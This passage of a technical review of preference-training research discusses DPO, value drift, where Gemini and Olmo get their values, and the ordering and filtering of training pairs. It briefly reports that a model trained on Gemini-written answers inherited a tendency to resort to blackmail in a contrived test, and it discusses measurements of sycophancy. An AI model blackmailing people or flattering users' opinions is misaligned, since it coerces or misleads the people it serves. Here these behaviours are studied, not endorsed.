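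A larger β is usually understood to keep a DPO model closer to the reference model. The paper's claim that smaller values do this, and that an experiment with different values confirms it, is harder to accept. It also conflicts with the paper's own account of PPO, in which a large β holds the model in place. To reach a margin of 3 under DPO, the chosen answer must gain 30 nats on the rejected one if β is 0.1, but only 6 if β is 0.5, so a fully trained model moves less when β is large.

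In a short run the order can reverse, because the gradient contains a factor of β and a larger β can speed up the first steps. That might explain the experiment's result, but it would not mean that a small β keeps the model close to the reference model.

### Why PPO and SimPO moved less

The differences between algorithms may come as much from the training settings as from the algorithms themselves. Bhatia and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for DPO, 20 times the 0.0000005 they used for the other two. They chose each setting from published recommendations, which is reasonable for comparing typical recipes, but the higher rate strongly favored larger changes under DPO.

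The researchers attribute SimPO's smaller shifts to its fixed margin, since the push on a pair weakens once the chosen answer leads by enough. If so, the stances should have levelled off early. According to the appendix, Llama's support for immigration came close to its peak only at the end of SimPO training, and its stances on four other topics did so only after 90% of training. (The main text puts the point for immigration at 34% of training.) The appendix figures suggest that the model was still learning slowly when the researchers stopped training.

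For PPO, the paper's explanation is the KL penalty. But PPO did shift models trained on Alpaca. When the labels favoured opposition, it raised the opposing share by 0.37 on immigration, 0.42 on climate action and 0.54 on economic policy, each more than DPO did. The appendix prints the same magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, almost certainly a copying error, so it is unclear which model these figures describe.

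If the penalty was the same in both sets of runs, as the listed settings suggest, it cannot explain the difference between them. The spread of rewards might explain it, because that spread limits how fast a model can learn through reinforcement learning. A model trained on WildChat seldom opposed immigration, so nearly all its answers would have received similar rewards. The Alpaca-trained model must have opposed immigration at least 13% of the time, because DPO lowered that share by 13 percentage points when the labels favoured support. PPO therefore had some opposing answers to reward.

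### Whether training acts on style or on honesty

Stances show what a model says after training, but not which of its internal features the training used. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) studied these features in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoders had already broken down the models' internal representations into thousands of features with short descriptions. The researchers froze each model and trained a small adapter to reduce the SimPO loss on UltraFeedback. The adapter could only strengthen or weaken those features at one layer.

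A language model classified the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concern ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features concern formatting, lists and punctuation. The adapter raised the share of active features that were style features by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one. It lowered the share of alignment features by 44% and 54%, respectively.

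Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the loss again, because how often the adapter uses a feature does not show how much that feature helps.

| Changes left in place | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| All except alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| All except style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| All except both groups | 5.45 | 4.10 |

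In the small model, nearly all of this damage came from losing the style features. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the small model and almost 6 times as much in the larger one. The adapter had learned to tell chosen from rejected answers largely by their presentation.

This is the most direct evidence that UltraFeedback teaches style ahead of honesty, but it is seriously weakened by the fact that the adapter ruined the models' writing. On AlpacaEval 2, the 9-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 75.7% to zero. Ordinary SimPO training of the whole model left its mathematics intact. An adapter confined to one layer may rely on style because that is what it can control there.

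Style was also less essential than it appears from the table. When the researchers trained a new adapter for the larger model without access to the style features, the model's loss reached 2.62, almost as low as before, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 62.1 to 62.8. The smaller model's TruthfulQA score rose more, from 56.1 to 60.1, though its loss stayed much higher at 3.90. At least in the larger model, other features, which need not have concerned honesty, could lower the loss almost as much when style was unavailable.

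### Evidence from Gemini

Production models go through far more training than these experiments include. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* is a short 2026 Google DeepMind post by Josh Engels and colleagues. It compared the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pretraining and SFT. The tests covered moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and cheating on a programming task. It also scored both versions' responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts.

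The two versions scored similarly throughout, which surprised the team. Most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour therefore seems to be in place before reinforcement learning begins. The team warns against applying the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

The comparison has no pretraining-only model, so it cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested instead that the company's reinforcement learning for safety is weak. The post does not describe which rewards the later training used, so those rewards may have barely addressed the behaviours in question.

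SFT can also pass on values that an earlier model acquired through preference training. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. When the fully trained Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model picked up two of Gemini's habits, doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. It largely did not pick them up when trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts.

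Removing the prompts most closely linked to a habit had almost no effect on it, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed it. The habit therefore came from the training answers, including ones that a filter would not flag.

The neutral answers in WildChat may also reflect preference training, because they came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. So even if SFT sets a model's values, as Bhatia and colleagues found, preference training could have set them earlier, in the model that generated the SFT data.

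### Evidence from Olmo

Olmo 3 offers a good check on the Gemini result because its developers released the model at every stage of training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* used 43,960 queries that each set two values against each other, and ranked 265 values by how strongly the 7-billion-parameter Olmo favoured them. It found large changes during both SFT and DPO but little change during the reinforcement learning that followed, perhaps because that last stage rewarded only answers a program could check.

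SFT made Olmo safer, and DPO partly undid this. Values such as responsiveness to trauma fell in the ranking, while luxury and goal orientation rose. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted the changes under DPO from the preference data alone. They took the difference between Olmo's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers and measured how well it aligned with each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74. However, most of the change was due to Olmo refusing less often.

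Reversing the labels on a sample of the DPO data produced larger changes than the original labels did, this time towards refusal. SFT had already taught Olmo to refuse, so the result agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' claim that DPO strengthens an existing tendency more easily than it reverses one.

In a separate run on the harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF, Olmo became less safe even though the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. Both were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. The value gap does not show this problem because it compares the two answers with each other and not with the model's own.

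How much DPO changes sycophancy also depends on the training recipe. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) scores how closely a model's pattern of sycophancy after each training stage resembles the finished model's. On one set of questions, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 0.46 after SFT and 0.92 after DPO. The version trained to reason at length had already reached 0.92 after SFT, and DPO added almost nothing. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) finds that in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the effect of a user's stated opinion on the model's agreement more than doubled during DPO, from 19 points to 42.

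So preference training can change values noticeably even with ordinary data. Olmo's results are compatible with the small political shifts in *Value Drifts*, because refusing requests and agreeing with the user are different behaviours from taking sides on immigration, and the chosen and rejected responses in preference data may differ much more in refusal and agreement than in political stance.

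### Contrast, anchoring and what SFT has already settled

Lack of contrast is the best-supported reason why UltraFeedback moved political stances so little. With the same listed settings, DPO moved immigration stances by about 0.5 in roughly 900 steps on the synthetic pairs, but by only about 0.1 in some 5,700 steps on UltraFeedback. The larger shift on the synthetic pairs shows that DPO could still change the SFT model's stances.

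However, every synthetic pair concerns one of the 11 topics, while most of UltraFeedback concerns something else. The larger shift could therefore come partly from having more relevant pairs, and not only from the wider gap within each pair. Mixing a few hundred high-contrast pairs into ordinary data would help to separate the two effects.

Anchoring matters most when developers want to undo a value. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They used SFT to make eleven models that ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, then trained each further on different mixtures of the two parties' answers.

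A second round of SFT brought every model to an even balance when each side supplied between 40% and 60% of the new answers. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even balance. For some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture restored the balance.

This may reflect the kind of data DPO uses rather than a general resistance to changing a model's values. SFT examples show the model how often to give each answer, whereas preference labels only compare answers. If the labels are evenly split, they cancel out, and the ideal DPO solution is the reference model itself. With β at 0.1, a model that starts out favoring one answer 99 to 1 would return to even odds only if about 61% of the labels favored the other answer. GRPO also learns from differences in reward, and there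 are none when the model always gives the same answer.

Anchoring is hard to separate from the idea that SFT has already settled a model's values, because the SFT model is the reference model. Liu and colleagues' stability experiments help a little. They took models that leaned Democratic at the end of training and fine-tuned them briefly on Republican answers. Among models that had leaned Democratic since their first round of SFT, 28% of the Democratic answers flipped, compared with 83% among models that had first leaned Republican and shifted over two later stages. With only one later stage, the figures were 26% and 37%. An early preference can therefore survive later training that reverses the model's answers, but how strongly it survives depends on that training.

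## Experiments that order or filter pairs by difficulty

Developers can also influence what a model learns by choosing which preference pairs it sees and in what order. Several groups have tried sorting pairs by difficulty, with conflicting results. One method discards the hardest half of the data and another trains only on the hardest tenth, yet both usually beat training on all the data.

### How consistently models find the same pairs hard

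Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured a pair's difficulty by its learned step, the earliest training step after which its reward margin stays above 0.4 for the rest of the run. They computed it only for held-out pairs, so that a pair would not look easy just because the model had trained on it early. The threshold is demanding because at β = 0.01, the value in their training runs, the log-probability of the chosen answer must rise by more than 40 nats relative to that of the rejected answer.

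One study trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten different subsets of the data each, and followed 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs through the 40 runs. The training step at which a pair was learned ranged from 1 to 948, and the models learned the pairs in a similar order in every run. Which pairs a model learns late therefore depends much more on the data than on the model or the random seed. This extends what Deng and colleagues found for two Llama models.

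Finding the learned step of every pair in a large dataset would mean testing the model after every update, so Gao and colleagues used validation loss as a substitute that takes less compute. They split the dataset into random halves, trained a model on each half with DPO, and recorded each model's DPO loss on the half it had not seen. They did this three times and averaged each pair's three losses. For each of the four models, validation loss and learned step had a correlation of 0.92 or 0.93.

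A validation loss of 0.69 corresponds to a margin of zero. A pair's loss should stay near that value if no other pair reflects the same preference. A loss well above 0.69 means that training on other pairs has pushed the model towards this pair's rejected answer. Pairs classed as "hard" by validation loss therefore include both kinds.

### What happened when hard pairs were left out

Gao and colleagues then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7k, a smaller and more carefully curated dataset. They compared ordinary DPO on all the pairs in random order, DPO on all the pairs sorted from easy to hard, and DPO on only the easiest 50% (UltraFeedback) or 60% (Argilla-7k) in random order. Each run lasted one epoch, and the reward model ArmoRM judged the answers.

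In the sorted runs, performance fell once training reached the hard pairs. Training on only the easy pairs gave similar results whether they were sorted or shuffled, so most of the benefit came from excluding hard pairs rather than from sorting. The hard pairs hurt performance more in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than in Argilla.

The resulting method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the raw win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. After adjusting for answer length, the gains shrink to 12.0 points for Mistral-7B and 6.7 points for Llama-3-8B, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method favours longer answers.

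The DPO baseline also came from an earlier paper with its own training settings, so some of the gain may be due to tuning. WPO, a DPO variant that uses all the data, reached raw win rates of 23.7% and 22.2% on the same two models.

### Whether hard pairs exceed the model's capacity

Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. They tested three other explanations with Mistral-7B and the Argilla data.

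Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, as a test for wrong labels, did not help. But this test would fail even if many labels were wrong, because if 30% of those pairs were mislabelled, flipping all of them would leave 70% mislabelled. On UltraFeedback, flipping only the labels that conflicted with ArmoRM's scores raised Mistral's raw win rate by just 0.6 points. This is better evidence that label errors are not the main cause, provided that ArmoRM can detect them.

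Mixing random pairs into every batch made no difference, which rules out the possibility that the sorted order made the model forget the easy pairs when it moved on to the hard ones. That explanation was already unlikely, because ordinary DPO mixes easy and hard pairs throughout and still did worse than training on easy pairs alone. Changing the learning rate did not prevent or delay the decline either.

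The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from comparing model sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on sorted data and found that performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. A wrong label should not become more useful as a model grows, so this suggests that some pairs were too hard for the smaller models.

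However, a larger model might also be less affected by bad pairs. The percentages are the peaks of curves fitted to scattered results from one model family and 7,000 pairs. Capacity is plausibly part of the explanation, but these experiments do not separate its effect from that of label noise.

### Using hard pairs for supervised fine-tuning

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that developers should keep the hard pairs but train on them differently. They measure difficulty by the rating gap, which takes no extra work because the dataset already includes the ratings. They report that about half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a gap below 1.0. But in their counts, about 31% are below 1.0 and 50% are below 1.5, so the "half" probably includes pairs with a gap of exactly 1.

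The MixDPO paper divided UltraFeedback into three bands by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Training on pairs with larger gaps converged faster and produced higher win rates. The MixDPO method therefore applies DPO to the pairs in order of decreasing gap, then switches to SFT on the chosen answers for the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5.

The table compares it with DPO and Selective DPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Arena-Hard consists of difficult user requests, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

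| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 4.98 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

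MixDPO beats DPO on most of these measures but loses to it on Arena-Hard with Llama. Selective DPO's length-adjusted advantage over DPO disappears on both models with a different judge and a retrained model, so the original gain looks fragile.

It is doubtful that MixDPO helps a model learn subtle preferences. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest difference between scores in the dataset. If so, any gap below 0.5 is zero, and all 7,387 "difficult" pairs are ties with arbitrarily chosen winners. On those pairs, DPO would learn from noise, while SFT would just imitate one of two equally good answers.

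SFT teaches little about how the two answers differ, even when the preference is real, and it helped only when few of the pairs went to SFT. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold to 1.5, half the pairs went to SFT and the raw win rate fell to 2.6%, below the 10.2% of the model before preference training.

A control experiment supports the claim that the hardest pairs are unsuitable for DPO. When Pang and colleagues gave the hardest tenth to DPO and the next-hardest tenth to SFT, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. They suspect likelihood displacement is the cause. However, when they removed the pairs most prone to displacement, as measured by CHES scores, DPO did slightly worse than on the full dataset, which is evidence against that explanation.

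### Training on easy pairs first

Curriculum learning keeps all the data but presents it from easy to hard. Curri-DPO (2024) was an early application of this to DPO. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), Curri-DPO uses a judge to rank four answers to each prompt, then trains in three stages. The first stage pairs the best answer with the worst, the second pairs it with the third-best, and the last pairs it with the second-best. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

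That design changes several things at once, so a gain over DPO may not come from the order. Resetting the reference model returns every margin to zero and every pair's weight to one half, which lets the model move further from its starting point. To account for this, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) included a control in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* that assigned pairs to stages at random.

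One experiment sorts pairs by two measures. The first is the gap between a judge's scores for the two answers. The second is prompt complexity, measured by how much perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts the text) varies across ten sampled answers to the prompt. The two measures are nearly uncorrelated (0.12 on UltraFeedback). Dividing each into thirds gives a grid of nine cells, and training proceeds from the easiest cell to the hardest.

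| Training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.2% | 28.6% |
| Stages filled at random | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Sorted by prompt complexity only | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Sorted by score gap only | 38.5% | 32.1% |
| Sorted by both, fixed path | 41.2% | 35.1% |
| Sorted by both, path chosen during training | 41.8% | 35.6% |

Random stages did no better than ordinary DPO, so the order mattered here. Three human raters compared answers to 300 prompts and preferred the fixed-path model in 58% of comparisons and standard DPO in 27%. The fixed-path model's advantage was largest, 12.8 percentage points, on complex prompts with similar answers, compared with 4.2 points in the easiest cell.

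Li and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of gradient variance, but part of their argument is wrong. They say that when two answers are close in quality, the reward margin stays near zero and the pair's weight swings between 0 and 1. But margins from −0.5 to 0.5 give weights from 0.62 to 0.38. The experimental results do not depend on this explanation.

Other methods use a similar order. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, a 2026 paper on managing online reviews, sorts pairs from the most different answers to the most similar. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) train a model on mathematics in two phases. The first compares the best approach to a problem against seven alternatives, and the second compares better and worse attempts that use the same approach.

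The average gap in quality is smaller in the second phase, but only a quarter of its pairs have a gap below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 64.2% of problems on one test before training, 66.1% after the first phase and 69.8% after the second. The smaller gaps may not explain the second phase's gain, because its pairs also included newly corrected solutions.

### A curriculum for safety

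Kumar and colleagues directly tested how curricula affect a value by measuring how often models comply with harmful requests. They first had to filter the data to keep only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. In the public safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the chosen answers were unsafe, and in HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected answers were safe.

The experiment started with three models whose safety training others had removed. Each model answered every prompt. A pair counts as easy if the model's own answer resembles the safe answer more than the unsafe one. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over the three models and three benchmarks.

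| Method | Order of pairs | Reference model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Updated | 19.1% |
| Competence sampling | Random from a growing pool | Fixed | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Growing pool within each of three stages | Updated | 9.9% |

The sequential version uses the same pairs and number of steps as standard DPO, so it isolates the effect of order. It reduced harmful answers by about four points. The reduction is modest but appears in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

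Competence sampling did much better, though it changes how often each pair appears as well as the order. It starts with a small pool of the easiest pairs and adds harder ones as the pool grows with the square root of elapsed training time. If the pool starts almost empty, a pair at difficulty rank d (0 for the easiest, 1 for the hardest) appears 2(1 − d) times as often as under ordinary sampling. Over five epochs, the model trains on a pair from the easiest tenth about 9.5 times on average and one from the hardest tenth about 0.5 times.

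Competence sampling is in effect a gentler version of Selective DPO's filter. Staged-Competence applies the schedule separately within each third of the data, so many more hard pairs get a full share of training, and it had the best results of all. This may be because hard pairs are useful when their labels are clean, but Staged-Competence also updates the reference model, which could explain the results instead.

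### Training on only the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite of Selective DPO. They score each pair by its reward margin under a Llama-3 model already trained with DPO, then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They reason that pairs with small margins have larger weights, so the model learns more from them.

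The argument assumes that margins are not negative, but the method ranks pairs by signed margin, so it first selects any pairs that the scoring model orders wrongly. Many of these pairs are probably mislabelled.

Even so, across four datasets, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest tenth of pairs scored 17.9% to 20.6% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.8% to 18.7% after training on all pairs. But a random tenth scored 16.6% to 19.6%, so choosing the hardest pairs added only about one percentage point. On one dataset, the random tenth also beat the full set, which suggests that more DPO training is not always better and that any small subset has an advantage there.

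Qi and colleagues also report better results than with Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues' filter. But they limited every method to 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues kept 50% and had warned that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which is not how it works. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that hard pairs are better than easy ones.

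### Whether the difficulty measures explain the conflict

| Study | What makes a pair hard | What happens to hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High loss under models trained on other pairs | Dropped |
| Pang and colleagues | Small rating gap | SFT on the chosen answer |
| Li and colleagues | Small score gap and a complex prompt | DPO at the end |
| Kumar and colleagues | Model's own answer resembles the unsafe one | DPO later, sometimes less often |
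| Qi and colleagues | Low margin under an already aligned model | DPO on nothing else |

Most of these studies agree that easy pairs should come first and that ordinary DPO gains less from hard pairs than from easy ones. They disagree about what to do with the hard pairs, partly because they select different pairs. Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps overlapped heavily between easy and difficult pairs, and judged them a poor guide to difficulty. Pang and colleagues, using Gao and colleagues' validation losses, found a clear relationship between rating gaps and difficulty. A weak trend across thousands of pairs could produce both findings.

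The choice of difficulty measure also affects the results. MixDPO's length-adjusted win rate was 14.4% when Pang and colleagues sorted pairs by rating gap, 8.8% when they used the distance between the answers' embeddings, and 7.1% when they used a reward model's scores. Pairs with larger rating gaps tended to have more similar embeddings, so sorting by one of these measures would partly reverse the order produced by the other.

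But different measures of difficulty cannot explain why Gao and colleagues disagree with Qi and colleagues, since both use DPO margins from models other than the one being trained. Their experiments do differ in the share of data kept, the starting model and the amount of training, any of which could contribute to the disagreement.

Label quality probably explains more of the overall pattern. Kumar and colleagues had cleaned their labels, and training on hard pairs still improved their results, whereas hard pairs did the most harm in UltraFeedback. A direct test would be to train on the same hard pairs before and after people check the labels.

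### What the discarded pairs contain

Gao and colleagues looked at nine Argilla pairs, three from each of three levels of difficulty. In the easiest pairs, the rejected answers were in a giggling, childlike voice. The middle pairs, near the point where performance began to decline, had correct labels but needed harder skills, such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Two of the three hardest pairs appeared to be mislabelled. In one of them, the chosen answer was in the childlike voice and the rejected answer was a plain "Yes."

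Nine pairs are too few to describe a dataset, but they show how a filter could remove useful lessons along with errors. The mislabelled pair had a high loss because it contradicted a conspicuous rule that held elsewhere, to avoid the childlike voice. A correctly labelled exception to that rule would also have a high loss, so the filter could not distinguish it from an error.

In the earlier example with one subtle and one conspicuous feature, a typical pair has a loss of 0.11 at step 20, and an exception has a loss of 1.9. Dropping the hardest tenth of pairs by validation loss would remove every exception and nothing else, so the model could never learn to rely on the subtle feature.

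Filtering by rating gap has a similar drawback. UltraFeedback averages four scores, so a rule that removes pairs with small gaps would discard a pair that differs only in honesty long before one in which the chosen answer is simply fuller.

### Effects on truthfulness, mathematics and safety

The win rates in most of these studies would not reveal such a loss. They record which answer a judge model prefers overall, mostly on everyday requests. A model that had stopped admitting uncertainty might even score higher, given the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found in reward models. (They did not test ArmoRM.)

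Pang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of DPO and PPO as evidence that filtering out difficult pairs harms performance on trustworthiness tasks. Like Gao and colleagues, they tested Selective DPO models on TruthfulQA and the school mathematics test GSM8K.

| Model | Tested by | TruthfulQA, DPO → Selective | GSM8K, DPO → Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Gao and colleagues | 53.1 → 52.0 | 30.4 → 14.5 |
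| Mistral-7B | Pang and colleagues | 53.1 → 46.0 | 30.5 → 28.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gao and colleagues | 53.5 → 51.3 | 54.8 → 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Pang and colleagues | 53.5 → 53.9 | 52.5 → 52.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Gao and colleagues | 60.9 → 63.8 | 82.8 → 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gao and colleagues | 57.0 → 54.7 | 44.4 → 43.7 |

Truthfulness fell in four of the six comparisons, but the two groups' scores for Selective DPO on the same Mistral model differed by six points. That difference is larger than most of the changes in the table, so the evidence that filtering harms truthfulness is weak. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's TruthfulQA score from 52.0 to 57.2, above ordinary DPO.

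The evidence on mathematics is more consistent, as no model improved. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's large drop partly to the loss of difficult mathematical pairs, and partly to the model often finding the right answer but putting it in a conversational form that the test did not accept. With 60% of the pairs, Mistral's mathematics score recovered to 28.6.

The best evidence on safety comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained reward models on each selection and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows the models' accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions, and the last two columns show their accuracy on its reasoning questions.

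| Dataset | Safety, all pairs | Safety, 10% by Gao and colleagues' filter | Safety, hardest 10% | Reasoning, all pairs | Reasoning, hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 79.1% | 78.0% | 80.6% | 56.2% | 55.3% |
| Skywork | 80.1% | 79.9% | 84.5% | 83.5% | 61.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 75.4% | 76.3% | 70.6% | 69.0% |
| RLHFlow | 80.8% | 79.4% | 82.2% | 77.2% | 69.9% |

On all four datasets, reward models trained on the hardest tenth of pairs had the best safety scores but worse reasoning scores than models trained on the full data. A filter can therefore improve one quality while damaging another, which a single average would hide. The safety gains over the full data were only one to four points, and a language model trained with these reward models might not behave more safely.

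Kumar and colleagues' results show that a general measure such as ranking accuracy can miss large changes in a model's answers. On Qwen3-8B, Staged-Competence raised ranking accuracy on held-out safety pairs only slightly, from 86.1% to 88.8%. In the same comparison, the model's rate of harmful answers on the three benchmarks fell from 38% to 13%. The reduction was greatest for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data, such as malware, which made up about 2% of the training prompts. Across the three models, the rate of harmful answers to malware and cyberattack requests fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

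## Methods that help a model learn subtle preferences

Using more generators, moving near-ties to SFT as MixDPO does, and normalizing each reward separately all help models learn subtle preferences in some settings. Sorting and filtering change which pairs a model trains on, but not the competition between obvious and subtle features inside each pair. Several newer methods target that competition. Most of them weaken the obvious feature and leave the model to learn the subtle one from the remaining signal.

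### Adding ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues describe a method called tie training. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. The developer picks the winner at random, then trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. In the hotel experiment described earlier, training on randomly labelled pairs of near-equal hotels raised accuracy from 64% to 87% when the irrelevant details favoured the worse hotel.

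Suppose the model gives answer A a reward m higher than answer B, only because A is longer. If the coin favours A, the pair raises the margin with weight σ(−m). If it favours B, the pair lowers the margin with weight σ(m). The average push against length is

½[σ(m) − σ(−m)] = ½ tanh(m/2).

This comes to 0.45 at a margin of 3, 0.12 at a margin of 0.5, and nothing at zero. Once the model is indifferent between the two answers, the push vanishes, so ties do not go on to teach a preference for short answers. (One tie with a fixed label still pushes an indifferent model towards whichever answer won the toss. These pushes cancel only across many ties.)

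This helps the model learn the subtle preference in the earlier two-feature example, where the conspicuous feature agreed with the label in 90% of pairs and the subtle one in all of them. Adding one tie per ordinary pair, with a difference of 1 in the conspicuous feature and none in the subtle one, lowers the conspicuous feature's agreement with the label to 70% across the combined data. If it were the only feature, its weight would then stop at log(7/3), about 0.85, instead of 2.2. Typical pairs therefore keep more of their gradient weight σ(−m), and the subtle feature's weight grows faster. If the ordinary pairs count as much in the loss as before, the model begins to rank the exceptions correctly after just over 50 steps instead of about 250, although each step now covers twice as many pairs.

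In the hotel experiment, accuracy stayed at 92% when the irrelevant details kept their usual relation to quality, and rose from 74% to 83% when they had no relation to it. In the small neural network, accuracy rose from about 25% to 70% on data with the spurious features reversed. It is unclear how many ties this took, because the paper defines its mixing parameter as the share of ordinary pairs but describes it as the share of ties in the network experiment. The setting of 0.3 for the hotels could therefore mean 30% ties or 70%.

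Tie training adds little computation, but developers have to make the ties. If they know the spurious feature, they can edit it directly. If they only suspect several features, they can rewrite answers to vary each one while preserving the content. Moya and colleagues also suggest building tie-like pairs across different prompts when the feature is unknown, but they consider making ties at scale an open problem.

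### Choosing which ties to use

Training on ties has no effect on average when the model is already indifferent between the two answers, so *Selective Tie Learning* selects the ties with the largest effect. Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary pairs. They then build a pool of ties by pairing each winning answer with a copy that differs only in its spurious features. They score these ties with the trained model and train a new model on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

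One score estimates a tie's influence, which is how much adding the tie would reduce the spurious part of the model's margins after the other weights have adjusted. Influence depends on how strongly the tie pushes the weights and in what direction, and some ties would increase the model's reliance on spurious features. In the log-linear tests, predicted influence had the same sign as the measured effect for 99.8% of ties. Computing influence requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature.

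The score that takes less compute is the absolute margin |m|. If the feature differences in the pool follow a normal distribution shaped like that of the ordinary data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 3 then has about 22 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.5.

Accuracy on hotels with reversed details was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by margin and 74.6% with 500 random ties. A second task used safety pairs in which the safe answer always won and usually contained more emojis. With the emoji pattern reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Selecting ties by margin also requires a preliminary training run and a forward pass over each answer in the pool.

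If some pairs are wrongly labeled as ties, selection by margin would tend to pick those pairs first. A model may strongly prefer one of two supposedly equal answers because it relies on a spurious feature, or because that answer really is better. These controlled tasks could not reveal this problem.

### Cancelling the average style difference

Some datasets already contain pairs of equally good answers in which one is misleadingly labeled as better. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied models that had just learned new facts from documents. They paired a reference answer, labeled as chosen, with the model's own attempt, labeled as rejected. For questions on a set of long articles, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO lowered the probability of the correct facts along with that of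 the style.

In one method, a judge model identifies which pairs differ factually and which differ only in style. The method reverses the labels of the style-only pairs and leaves the other labels unchanged. If a share p of the pairs has a factual difference, each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 2/3 and the style signals add up to 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0, so only the factual signal remains in the first update.

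Dropping the style-only pairs would not achieve this, because the factual pairs also differ in style. In a test without the reversal, accuracy on the article questions was 55.8%, slightly below the model's 56.2% before preference training. The full method reached 59.2% at its best checkpoint and 58.0% at the end. Across three random seeds, the best checkpoints averaged 58.6% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

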